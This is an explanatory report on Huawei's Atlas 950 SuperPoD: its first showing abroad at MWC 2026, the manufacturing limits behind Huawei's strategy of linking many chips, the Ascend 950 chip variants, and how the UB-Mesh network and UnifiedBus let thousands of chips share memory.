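# Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD and its first showing outside China

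## What did Huawei show in Barcelona in March 2026?

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is a room-sized AI computer from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment, phones and chips. It connects up to 8,192 of Huawei's own AI chips and is meant to let software use them as if they were one. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced it in September 2025, and Fortune (2025) quoted him describing a SuperPoD as "a single logical machine, made up of multiple physical machines". Less than six months later, Huawei took it abroad for the first time, to the Mobile World Congress (MWC), the telecom industry's annual trade fair, held in Barcelona from 2 to 5 March 2026. Seaway Zhang, president of Huawei's computing product line, presented the system on the first day.

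Huawei's claims were mostly about size. In its announcement of 2 March, Huawei (2026) said that each cabinet holds 64 chips, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs), and that the whole system holds up to 8,192. That makes 128 cabinets of processors, and another 32 hold the communications equipment that connects them, according to TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time*, a summary of reporting by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Staff at the fair said the system takes up about 1,000 square metres and delivers roughly 8 exaFLOPS of computing power in one number format or 16 in another, according to Li Na's (2026) *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, published by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second.

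Zhang launched several smaller machines alongside the Atlas 950. The Atlas 850E also runs on NPUs but is air-cooled, so it fits an ordinary data centre. A buyer can start with 8 NPUs and grow to 1,024. The Atlas 950 needs liquid cooling throughout, as 张 (2026) noted for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, and an operator with an air-cooled hall would have to install that first. The TaiShan 950 SuperPoD links servers in the same way for general-purpose computing, such as running databases, and its servers share 48 terabytes of memory. Huawei calls it the first product of its kind. The TaiShan 500 and TaiShan 200 are servers for smaller workloads.

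Huawei aimed all of this at carriers, the companies that run mobile networks. It argued that networks will soon serve AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users, and that carriers will then need far more computing power. According to Towson (2026), an account by a consultant who attended at Huawei's expense, Zhang said they will need 10 to 100 times as much computing, 5 to 10 times as much memory, and answers in under 20 milliseconds. These are a vendor's forecasts, and Towson gives no source for them.

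The computers were only part of what Huawei showed. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Takes Over Main Hall, Prepares for 6G with AI Network* (2026), a report from Huawei's stand, the largest at the fair, leads with mobile networks. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei unveils AI Centric Network roadmap* (2026) starts with radio equipment and describes the SuperPoDs as a "computing backbone" behind it.

### What stood on the stand

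Huawei displayed some Atlas 950 hardware, or something that looked like it. Towson photographed it at Huawei's exhibit and blurred out the technical information. Nordin (2026), in *MWC Barcelona 2026*, covered the same fair for the Swedish IT company Aixia, also as Huawei's guest, and confirms that this was the system's first showing outside China. Nordin describes all 160 cabinets, but the description seems to be based on the specification rather than on what was displayed. Neither visitor reported how many cabinets were there, whether the hardware was switched on, or whether it ran a model.

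Huawei almost certainly did not show a complete system in Barcelona. A complete one needs about 1,000 square metres, and no visitor described anything that large. The full configuration also uses the Ascend 950DT chip, which was due in the fourth quarter of 2026 according to Huawei's published schedule, as Li Na reported it. Nordin still called the chip "upcoming" in March. A related chip, the Ascend 950PR, was due in the first quarter, so a cabinet in Barcelona could have held some of those, early samples of the 950DT, or no working processors.

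Later reports make it less clear what Huawei showed in Barcelona. In March, Levi Li (2026) reported in *Huawei takes 8,192-chip Atlas 950 global*, in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, that Barcelona was the system's first overseas showcase. In July, Li (2026) wrote in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* that Huawei would display the system publicly for the first time at a conference in Shanghai. In August, 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, explicitly distinguished the overseas launch in Barcelona from the real machine's first public appearance, which came later in Shanghai.

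If 陶 is right, Towson may have photographed a mock-up or an unfinished cabinet. But 陶 may have meant only that Shanghai was the first place where several cabinets stood together as a system, in which case the single cabinet in Barcelona could have been genuine. The published accounts do not establish which is true.

### The ideas behind the figures

Almost every number from Barcelona depends on how language models use hardware, so it helps to have the basic vocabulary.

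An AI accelerator is a chip designed to multiply and add large blocks of numbers very fast. A language model consists mostly of such blocks, and the numbers in them are its parameters. Passing a list of 1,000 numbers through a block of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a million multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can do thousands at once, while an ordinary processor does them in much smaller batches. Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, calls its accelerators GPUs, for graphics processing units, because they grew out of chips for drawing images. Nordin explains that Huawei instead built its Ascend NPUs from the start around a unit for matrix calculations.

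Training sets a model's parameters. Given the words "The capital of France is", an untrained model might assign "Paris" a tiny probability. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this process over an enormous amount of text. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and keep exchanging their corrections, so one slow chip can hold up all the others. Inference is split into many separate requests, so a fault in one place doesn't necessarily affect the rest.

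Models handle text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. Huawei argued in Barcelona that contexts had grown from thousands of tokens to millions.

Suppose someone gives a model a 2,000-token report and asks for a 100-token summary. The chip can process all 2,000 tokens together in a stage called prefill, which is limited mainly by the speed of the chip's arithmetic. In the next stage, decode, the model produces the summary one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. This takes 100 passes through the model. On each pass, the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory but does rather little arithmetic with them, so memory is the bottleneck. The chip also keeps its intermediate results for every token so far in what engineers call the KV cache, which gets very big with a context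 of a million tokens. Towson noted from Zhang's talk that the KV cache is "a big challenge".

Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Bandwidth is the amount of data that can move in a second. Huawei's two new chips share one processor design, as the research group Epoch AI points out, but differ in their memory. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) lists 128 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes a second for the 950PR, and 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT.

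If a model has 100 gigabytes of parameters and uses all of them for every token, reading them once takes 62.5 milliseconds on the 950PR and 25 on the 950DT. In ordinary token-by-token decoding, this limits each user to 16 tokens a second on the 950PR and 40 on the 950DT, although the two chips do arithmetic equally fast. Serving many users in the same pass raises a chip's total output but not the speed for each user. Huawei therefore intends the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training.

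Computing power is measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, but a FLOPS figure means little without its number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Eight bits (FP8) allow 256 patterns and four bits (FP4) only 16, so FP4 rounds numbers more. In the most common versions of the two formats, 2.4 becomes 2.5 in FP8 and 2 in FP4. But the Ascend 950 chips do twice as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP8, and FP4 numbers take up half the memory. Rounding is more harmful in training, which depends on adding up many tiny corrections. Tom's Hardware, writing about an even larger Huawei system, quoted the FP8 figure for training and the FP4 figure for inference.

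The figures given at the fair are theoretical maxima for one chip multiplied by the number of chips. Forrester gives each Ascend 950 chip 1 petaFLOPS (0.001 exaFLOPS) in FP8 and 2 in FP4. For 8,192 chips, that comes to 8.2 and 16.4 exaFLOPS, which match the staff's figures of 8 and 16. The 1,152 terabytes of shared memory that 张 reported is likewise 8,192 times the 144 gigabytes of a 950DT, counting 1,024 gigabytes to the terabyte. These figures can be calculated without a working system, and a real model will use only some fraction of the peak.

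How large a fraction depends a good deal on the links between the chips. Bandwidth matters there too, and so does latency, the delay before data arrives. Take a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second with a delay of 3 microseconds, which is the round-trip time that 张 gives for UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for joining the chips. A message of one gigabyte needs 10 milliseconds, and the delay hardly counts. A message of one kilobyte needs 10 nanoseconds, and the delay is 300 times as long as the sending. More bandwidth does nothing for chips that exchange many small messages. (Zhang's 20 milliseconds is a different latency altogether: the time that a customer waits for an answer, which is several thousand times longer.)

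Chips can be added by scaling out or scaling up. Scaling out means adding separate servers over an ordinary network, which works well when the servers have little to exchange, as when two copies of a model answer different users. Scaling up means enlarging one tightly linked machine. A model that fills 1,000 gigabytes needs the memory of at least seven 950DTs. If each layer of the model is spread over all seven, the chips have to combine partial results repeatedly for every token, and over a slow network they would spend much of their time waiting. Nvidia's current racks scale up to 72 GPUs. Huawei claims it can scale up to 8,192 NPUs, and it then scales out by joining 64 SuperPoDs into what it calls a SuperCluster.

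Huawei argued for scaling up because conventional clusters waste more of their capacity and break down more often as they grow. In support, 张 and 陶 both cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs, which stopped 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. They blame slow links between servers, but the count shows only that big clusters fail often, not why, and a faster link does not keep a chip or a power supply from breaking.

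### How the press read it

Before the fair opened, Nikkei's English edition described Huawei as ready to take on Nvidia outside China and eager to "instill confidence that China can produce more advanced chips". Zuhair reproduced the passage in *Huawei’s ‘Claimed’ Rival to NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Systems*, for the hardware site Wccftech. According to TrendForce's summary, Nikkei also described the fair as a chance to meet overseas customers and put the commercial release in the fourth quarter of 2026, so visitors could not yet buy the system.

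The South China Morning Post read the launch in much the same way, according to the summary of its report in China Economic Review's *Huawei debuts AI computing clusters in challenge to Nvidia*. It presented the machines as an alternative to American systems and part of an effort to get round the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Li Na, at Yicai, compared the system with Nvidia's newest rack and concluded that Huawei had more computing power in total and Nvidia more in each rack. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026) instead attributed Nvidia's advantage to CUDA, the software that most AI developers already use, and to the number of its machines already at work in laboratories and companies.

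Open doubt was rarer, though Zuhair fairly pointed out that Huawei's own disclosures were the only source for its large lead over Nvidia. But Zuhair's article also wrongly put all 8,192 chips in a single rack, which it took as a sign that Huawei was pushing power and heat to extremes, and it gave the 16 exaFLOPS as a 16-bit figure when the format is FP4.

The coverage included little about who outside China would buy the system. Towson (2026), in *MWC 2026 Takeaway 2*, guesses at a low-cost strategy for poorer countries. According to the article, a carrier would have to provide high-voltage substations, floors that can bear the load, and liquid cooling for 15 to 19 megawatts before the cabinets arrived. Towson mentions Etisalat, STC and Converge ICT, carriers in the Gulf and the Philippines, as examples of companies that would have to be willing to build this, but reports no order from any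 of them.

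## Why does Huawei link thousands of chips instead of making faster ones?

Huawei builds computers this large mainly because it can't get single chips made that match Nvidia's. Eric Xu was fairly open about this when announcing the Atlas 950 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference, in Shanghai on 18 September 2025. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, began with five points from the previous year's conference. Arranged as an argument, they run roughly like this:

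1. AI can keep advancing only if the supply of computing power lasts, and most demand for computing now comes from AI.
2. Chip factories in mainland China will lag behind the best "for a relatively long time".
3. A lasting supply therefore has to rest on manufacturing processes that China can actually use.
4. So Huawei should change how computers are built, and get its gains by joining many chips into SuperPoDs and SuperClusters.

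The premises are fairly sound, but they support the conclusion less well, because linking chips doesn't produce more of them and Huawei is also trying to make faster chips.

### How far behind are China's factories?

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Names such as "7 nm" once referred to the size of a feature on the chip but are now more like brand names. The important measure is how many transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, fit on a square millimetre. Factories print transistors with light, and the newest nodes need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Forrester notes that US export controls keep those machines out of China. US rules of 2019 and 2020 also cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that runs the most advanced factories. Huawei now relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer,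 which has only the older deep ultraviolet machines. To print fine details with them, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times, which is slower and riskier.

SMIC has got further this way than many people expected. TechInsights took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found a new SMIC process called N+3, an improved 7 nm process that needs no EUV (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). SemiAnalysis, a rival research firm, opened the same processor and found wires only 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's newest laptop chips, according to Tom's Hardware. But the transistor density of SMIC's process was still 38% lower than that of Intel's. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also reports that SMIC's chips have become denser but remain much less efficient than foreign ones.

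Xu appears to be right about the lag. Epoch AI estimates that N+3 fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's next chips. It expects TSMC to keep a lead of about two to one until 2030, and doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before then.

Huawei has a plan for getting round it. In May 2026, Huawei (2026) presented what it calls the Tau scaling law, after the Greek letter that engineers use for a signal's delay. The idea is to shorten delays everywhere, from single transistors to the links between machines. One of the techniques, LogicFolding, splits a circuit across two stacked layers of silicon. Huawei hopes this approach will reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, G. Dan Hutcheson (2026) of TechInsights judged that there was "little new here".

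The first chip to use LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro, is already in a phone, and Bùi calls the results impressive in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. But a phone processor is small and draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip is several times larger and draws hundreds, so stacking two AI chips is much harder. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei's Ascend AI chips to use LogicFolding until 2030.

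### Can Huawei rely on the processes it has?

Xu's rule about using only what is available does not fit Huawei's record well. Huawei's first SuperPoD runs on the Ascend 910C. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of that chip found processor dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a larger wafer) from TSMC, and Huawei had got round US export controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company. So the machine Xu held up as the strategy's first success depended, at least in part, on a factory that Huawei could not count on using again.

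The Ascend 950 is a better test because, according to Epoch AI, its processor dies are made on SMIC's N+3 process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 would not be viable for AI chips because they are much larger than phone chips and defects would ruin too many of them.

Huawei seems to have designed around manufacturing defects by using smaller dies. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives an example that assumes 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, compared with about 35% of the 950's. The smaller die would double the share of the wafer that Huawei can use, but each chip would have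 less silicon for computing.

TechInsights was probably too pessimistic about whether SMIC could do it at all. By September 2026, Huawei said that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). TechInsights may still be right about yield, since sales don't show how many dies SMIC discards for each one that works.

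### Will demand keep growing?

David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave the keynote in September 2026. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports his estimate that AI models in China process about 500 trillion tokens a day, and the prediction that this will reach a million trillion by 2030, a 2,000-fold rise in about four years. Huawei has an obvious interest in a high forecast.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, showed in early 2025 how to train good models with much less computing power. If more models can be trained this way, perhaps nobody needs a computer with 8,192 chips. Xu raised this point in 2025 and replied that artificial general intelligence and robots would still need a massive amount of computing, but he offered little argument for it. He gave a better reply elsewhere in the same speech, when he said that DeepSeek's model had attracted so many users that Huawei's cloud staff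 worked around the clock to keep up with the traffic. In this case at least, a more efficient model increased the load on Huawei's chips.

### Does linking chips follow?

Even if all of Xu's premises are true, linking chips doesn't increase their total theoretical peak performance. 8,192 chips have the same peak in one SuperPoD as in 1,024 separate servers with eight chips each. Linking can change the share of that peak that a single job uses, known as model FLOPS utilisation (MFU).

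According to 财经网, Wang said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. Wang also cited a Huawei laboratory's simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster, in which SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips gave 2.75 times the MFU of eight-chip servers. If communication takes 40% of the time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. To reach 2.75, communication would have to take at least 64% of the time, or the SuperPoD would have to save time in some other way. "More than 40%" could mean 64%, but the gain comes from a vendor's simulation and is probably close to a best case.

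Huawei can also get more out of an old process by using larger dies or putting more of them in one package. Under Xu's roadmap, chip speed doubles with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970. Epoch AI calculates that most of this gain has to come from packaging, because SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser.

Huawei's latest plans suggest that it prefers faster chips where it can get them. In 2025, Xu announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with up to 15,488 chips. The Atlas 960E, which Wang presented a year later, has up to 4,096, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026). It is supposed to deliver 8 exaFLOPS in FP8, matching the full Atlas 950 with half as many chips. Although a larger version may still come, Huawei has used the doubling in speed per chip to build a smaller machine, which would be odd if linking chips had few drawbacks.

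### What it costs to use weaker chips

The most direct drawback of Huawei's approach is that it needs more chips. Nvidia's B300 has a peak of 13.5 petaFLOPS in FP4 and the Ascend 950 has 2, so Huawei needs almost seven chips to match one B300. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which means Huawei needs $135,000 of chips to match one B300. Huawei's chips compare much better when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, as it usually is in decode, because two 950DTs can read as much data per second as one B300 and cost about the same.

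The process node explains only part of this gap, so better lithography alone would not close it. The B300's two dies are each about 850 square millimetres, which is close to the largest a factory can print and a little over twice the size of the 950's. Even assuming a twofold advantage in density, which is generous to the older TSMC process used for the B300, size and density together account for a factor of about 4.2. The remaining factor of 1.6 has to come from things like circuit design, clock speed and power supply.

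Linking this many chips also takes a lot of electricity and a strong floor. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists a power draw of about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 chips, so the 128 processor cabinets of a full system would draw about 12.8 megawatts. The 32 communications cabinets and the cooling plant would need more power still. Each processor cabinet weighs 1,700 kilograms and stands on 0.84 square metres, a load of about two tonnes per square metre, which many ordinary floors could not carry.

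The links between chips use power and break down. For the Atlas 960E, Huawei developed a new optical component that sits close to the chip, and says that 5,500 of these replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules, or nearly 12 per chip. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip, and expects the system to run twice as long between faults. If so, ordinary modules would have caused around half of its faults.

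### From 2019 to the Atlas 900 A3

Huawei was interested in AI chips before its trouble with the United States began. Xu and two of Huawei's leading chip designers met in Shanghai in June 2017 to discuss whether to build a chip only for AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为AI芯片来时的路*, which draws on a recent Chinese book about Ascend. Opponents inside the company doubted there was enough demand. The Ascend 310 followed in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019.

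Research on UnifiedBus, the protocol that joins the chips, also began in 2019. Xu said in 2025 that Huawei decided to combine chips because it had no access to advanced process nodes. The dates fit this explanation only loosely, because Washington imposed its first ban in May 2019 but Huawei did not lose access to TSMC until the rules were tightened in 2020. Either its engineers expected the cut-off, or they started on UnifiedBus partly for other reasons and Huawei later built the strategy around it.

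The first result was the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which Huawei launched in March 2025. It links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips through UnifiedBus 1.0 and delivers up to 300 petaFLOPS, or 0.78 per chip. Xu did not name the number format, but it is almost certainly 16-bit, since the 910C has no native FP8 support. Huawei Cloud rents out the same system as CloudMatrix384.

By September 2025, Huawei had installed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers, and a year later TechNode reported more than 1,000. Xu concluded from the early installations that UnifiedBus 1.0 was "fully validated". The installations show that Huawei can build and sell such a machine in quantity, but they are weaker evidence for the Atlas 950, which uses a new version of the protocol and is meant to link 21 times as many chips.

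### Inside the Ascend 950

The 950PR and the 950DT share a processor die, so Huawei has to design and test only one. Xu listed several changes from the 910C.

One is HiF8, Huawei's own number format. Any 8-bit format has to divide its bits between range (how large or small a number can get) and precision. Ordinary FP8 fixes this division in advance, while HiF8 varies it, giving more precision to numbers near 1, which are common in AI models, and less to very large or very small ones. Xu said this gives precision close to that of the 16-bit format FP16 at the speed of FP8. The claim makes sense only if it means that a model trained in HiF8 ends up about as accurate as one trained in FP16, because 16 bits can distinguish 256 times as many values as 8 bits can.

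Another change makes the chip easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips used SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), which applies one instruction to a whole block of numbers at once and is efficient when the data are stored in a regular order. The 950 adds SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads"), in which many threads follow the same instruction but each can fetch data from a different place. Nvidia's CUDA works this way, and Epoch AI points out that Huawei gave up some of its scarce silicon to support it. Programs written for Nvidia's chips still won't run unchanged on the 950, but programmers who know CUDA will find more of it familiar.

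The chip also reads memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512. If a program needs 100 bytes from one place and 100 from another, the older chip has to read 1,024 bytes, while the 950 can read just 256. This helps recommendation systems, which constantly look up small entries scattered across enormous tables.

Xu put each chip's bandwidth for links to other chips at 2 terabytes a second, 2.5 times that of the 910C. Epoch AI thinks this figure counts both sending and receiving. If so, a 950DT can send data to other chips at 1 terabyte a second, a quarter as fast as it can read its own memory.

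### Why there are two versions

Prefill and decode need different memory because they perform very different numbers of operations on each byte they read. A parameter takes one byte in FP8 and needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. At its full FP8 speed of 1 petaFLOPS, the 950DT can perform 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The 950PR can perform 625 because its memory is slower.

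Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt takes about 4,000 operations per byte read from memory, so the arithmetic units stay busy on either chip and fast memory would be wasted. Decode for a single user takes only two operations per byte, which would use 0.8% of the 950DT's arithmetic capacity and 0.3% of the 950PR's. Decoding for 100 users together raises this to 200 operations per byte of parameters, but the chip must still read a separate KV cache for each user.

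Huawei therefore gave the 950PR a cheaper memory, HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT a faster one, HiZQ 2.0. Xu called both high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Epoch AI doubts that HiBL 1.0 is. In a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM and looks more like LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. The older 910C has as much memory as the 950PR and twice the bandwidth.

Epoch AI suspects that Huawei designed the 950PR around a shortage of HBM and saved what it could get for the 950DT. The timing supports this, since the 950PR went into mass production at the start of 2026, when Chinese factories made very little HBM. But Xu's technical reasons are also good. Nvidia sells a card without HBM that has almost the same speed and bandwidth as the 950PR, even though Nvidia has far better access to HBM.

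### The chips on sale

The chips that Huawei now lists in its products are somewhat weaker than those that Xu announced. Tom's Hardware covered the Atlas 350, a plug-in card with one 950PR. The 950DT is in the Atlas 950 itself and in an air-cooled server with eight chips, for which Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* gives the figures. Dividing each product's total by its number of chips gives the following:

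| Chip | Version | FP4 petaFLOPS per chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | As announced | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950PR | Atlas 350 card | 1.56 | 112 | 1.4 |
| 950DT | As announced | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| 950DT | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 1.78 | 96 | 4 |
| 950DT | Atlas 650E server | 1.56 | 96 | 4 |

The Atlas 950's chips reach 0.92 petaFLOPS in FP8 instead of 1, and the Atlas 650E's reach 0.80. The Atlas 950's links run at 1.68 terabytes a second instead of 2.

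The lower speeds probably come from partly faulty dies. Chip manufacturers commonly switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower grade. That would explain why the Atlas 350 and the Atlas 650E have exactly the same speed per chip despite their different memory, and why that speed is seven-eighths of the Atlas 950's. It would also fit what TechInsights expected of SMIC's yields.

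The cut in the 950DT's memory is larger, from 144 gigabytes to 96. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version has four stacks of 24 gigabytes, and 144 would take four stacks of 36. The bandwidth hasn't changed, so the chip can still decode as fast as Xu promised if the model fits in memory. But a model that fills 1,000 gigabytes now needs at least 11 chips instead of 7, and each chip has less room for the KV caches of users with long contexts.

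## How can 8,192 chips work as one computer?

*Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) uses "SuperPoD" for any large group of AI chips joined by fast links with little delay, a definition that also covers a Google system of 4,096 chips. Huawei's own definition also requires the machines to share one scheme of memory addresses, so that a chip in one cabinet can use memory in another. David Wang gave this definition in September 2026, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. UnifiedBus is supposed to provide both the links and the shared addresses.

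### From one cabinet to 160

The basic unit is a cabinet with 64 NPUs and 16 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software and prepare data for the NPUs. A buyer can add 64 NPUs at a time. Both kinds of chip sit on slim circuit boards called blades. According to 陶, the blades plug directly into one another at right angles, without a shared panel behind them. Huawei (2025) says this makes cables unnecessary for the electrical connections.

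Electrical links are cheap and reliable, but the signal fades quickly with distance. Xu said copper cables can connect two cabinets at most. The Atlas 950 therefore uses optical fibre between cabinets, and Xu claimed this has a range of over 200 metres. 陶 reports that the communications cabinets contain optical switches, which redirect the light from one fibre to another. A full system has 32 of these cabinets and 128 with processors.

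Huawei can't link every chip directly to every other, because 8,192 chips would need 33.5 million links. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement that Huawei's engineers chose instead. The 64 NPUs in a cabinet are connected as a grid, with eight boards of eight chips each. Every chip has a direct link to the seven others on its board and to the seven chips in the same position on the other boards. That takes 448 links instead of the 2,016 needed to join all 64 directly. A chip on board 2 can get data from a chip in a different position on board 5 through just one other chip, by either of two routes. The NPUs forward the data themselves.

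The same pattern repeats with whole cabinets. Sixteen cabinets form a four-by-four grid, and each links directly to the others in its row and column. This gives a group of 1,024 NPUs, and large switches join eight such groups into a system of 8,192.

Huawei named UB-Mesh as the topology of the Atlas 950, and the paper's largest version has 128 processor cabinets, like the Atlas 950. But the product can't be an exact copy, because Liao and colleagues' design joins neighbouring cabinets with electrical cables, while Xu announced optical links between all of them. Huawei didn't explain in its announcements how much of the traffic goes through the optical switches.

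### Most of the traffic stays close

UB-Mesh is designed around the way engineers divide up a large training job. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold part of every layer and combine their results after each layer. In sequence parallelism, they divide up a long text. These two techniques account for about 97% of the traffic in an in-house Huawei model with 2 trillion parameters, and engineers can usually keep that traffic among neighbouring chips. Data parallelism, in which separate copies of the model learn from different texts and then pool their corrections, accounts for only 1.3%.

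Liao and colleagues therefore make the network faster over short distances than over long ones. Each NPU has 72 lanes for sending data, and by default only 16 of them connect to other cabinets. If the Atlas 950 divides its bandwidth in the same way, each chip has about 0.44 terabytes a second, out of a total of 2, for traffic outside its cabinet.

Huawei says the 8,192 chips connect "without convergence", meaning that the network's bandwidth does not shrink at higher levels. This can still be true if all data leaving a cabinet can continue at full speed. Xu compared the machine's total of 16 petabytes a second with the peak traffic of the whole internet, but that total is just one chip's 2 terabytes a second multiplied by 8,192. Two halves of the machine may exchange data much more slowly.

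The paper also weakens the case for such a large SuperPoD, at least for training. In its simulations, doubling the bandwidth between cabinets from 16 to 32 lanes per chip improved performance by only 1.85%, and that was with contexts of at least 64,000 tokens. If bandwidth between cabinets matters little, most of the benefit may come from linking the first 64 chips. Wang's claim that large SuperPoDs give 2.75 times the utilisation of eight-chip servers doesn't settle this, because it leaves out the sizes in between.

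Mixture-of-experts models are a better argument for using thousands of chips. These models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If the experts sit on different chips, any chip may have to send small pieces of data to any other, so the traffic no longer divides neatly into neighbourhoods. Expert traffic was only 1.5% of the total in Huawei's example, but Liao and colleagues acknowledge that models with very many experts need much more of it.

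### How a chip reads another chip's memory

Suppose a program on NPU 7 needs a number stored in the memory of NPU 5,000, in a distant cabinet. The method below follows *A Story of Unified Bus* (2025), an essay by an engineer who worked on the early design, but the addresses are invented.

1. NPU 5,000 makes 10 gigabytes of its memory available to others. NPU 7 receives an identifier for this block, its starting address and its length.
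2. NPU 7 assigns the block to a range of its own addresses, say from 200 to 210 gigabytes.
3. The program runs a load instruction for the address at 203 gigabytes. The hardware finds that this lies 3 gigabytes into the block on NPU 5,000, and turns the instruction into a packet.
4. The packet travels through the cabinet as an electrical signal, crosses to the other cabinet as light, and arrives at the UnifiedBus controller on NPU 5,000. The controller fetches the number without interrupting whatever NPU 5,000 is calculating.
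5. The number travels back to NPU 7, and the program can use it.

A store instruction works much the same way, except that NPU 7 sends a number and NPU 5,000's controller writes it into memory. In both cases, the program uses the same instructions it would use for local memory.

On an ordinary network, the program sends a message instead. The receiving program has to set aside space for it, detect its arrival and process it. Large AI clusters avoid some of this work with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. RoCE is RDMA over Ethernet, the standard technology for data-centre networks.

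But even RoCE needs several steps that a load avoids. A processor writes a work order into its own memory and alerts the network card. The card fetches the order and sends a request to the other machine, whose card reads the data from memory. When the data arrives, the first card writes it into memory with a completion notice, which the processor has to check for. Much of the delay comes from PCIe, the connection between the network card and the rest of the server, because the data and instructions cross it several times.

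In *OpenURMA*, Bojie Li (2026) compared the two methods by building an open version of UnifiedBus from Huawei's public specification. In a simulation, fetching 64 bytes took about 500 nanoseconds with a UnifiedBus load and 2,186 with RoCE. The signals spent 200 nanoseconds on the wire in both cases, so nearly all of the difference came from processing at each end.

This is useful evidence, but it comes from a model of two machines, not from Ascend chips. Bojie Li checked the RoCE model against published measurements of an Nvidia network card, and it came within 5%. UnifiedBus had no comparable check because Huawei keeps its controller design closed. Bojie Li also appears to have written *A Story of Unified Bus*, and so is unlikely to be a disinterested outsider. The advantage also shrinks with distance. In a related test, UnifiedBus was about 3.4 times as fast when the wire added 100 nanoseconds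 each way, and 2.5 times as fast when it added 500.

*Co-Fabric* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a competing link, developed by the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems, that also lets chips load from and store to each other's memory. On a 64-chip system, the link cut the delay between machines by more than half compared with RoCE, and the DeepSeek R1 model ran 30% to 80% faster. These results aren't direct evidence about UnifiedBus, and IEIT has its own product to promote, but they make it more likely that the general approach works.

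Loads and stores are best for small pieces of data, because the program may have to wait for each one. For large transfers, UnifiedBus also offers asynchronous reads and writes, in which the program submits a request and continues without waiting, much as with RDMA. In Bojie Li's simulation, such a read took 757 nanoseconds, about a third of the RoCE figure, because the UnifiedBus controller is on the processor chip and avoids PCIe.

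### Keeping track of thousands of partners

A fast link between two machines doesn't guarantee a fast system of thousands of machines. RoCE in its usual form keeps a separate record for each pair of communicating programs. *A Story of Unified Bus* gives the example of a server running 128 program threads, each of which communicates with 128 threads on each of 1,024 other servers. The server needs 128 × 1,024 × 128 records, or nearly 17 million.

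UnifiedBus splits each record into two parts. One part, called a "jetty", belongs to a local thread and can send to any remote machine. The other part, a delivery channel, tracks deliveries to one remote machine, and all local threads share it. The same server then needs 128 jetties and 1,024 delivery channels, or 1,152 records in all.

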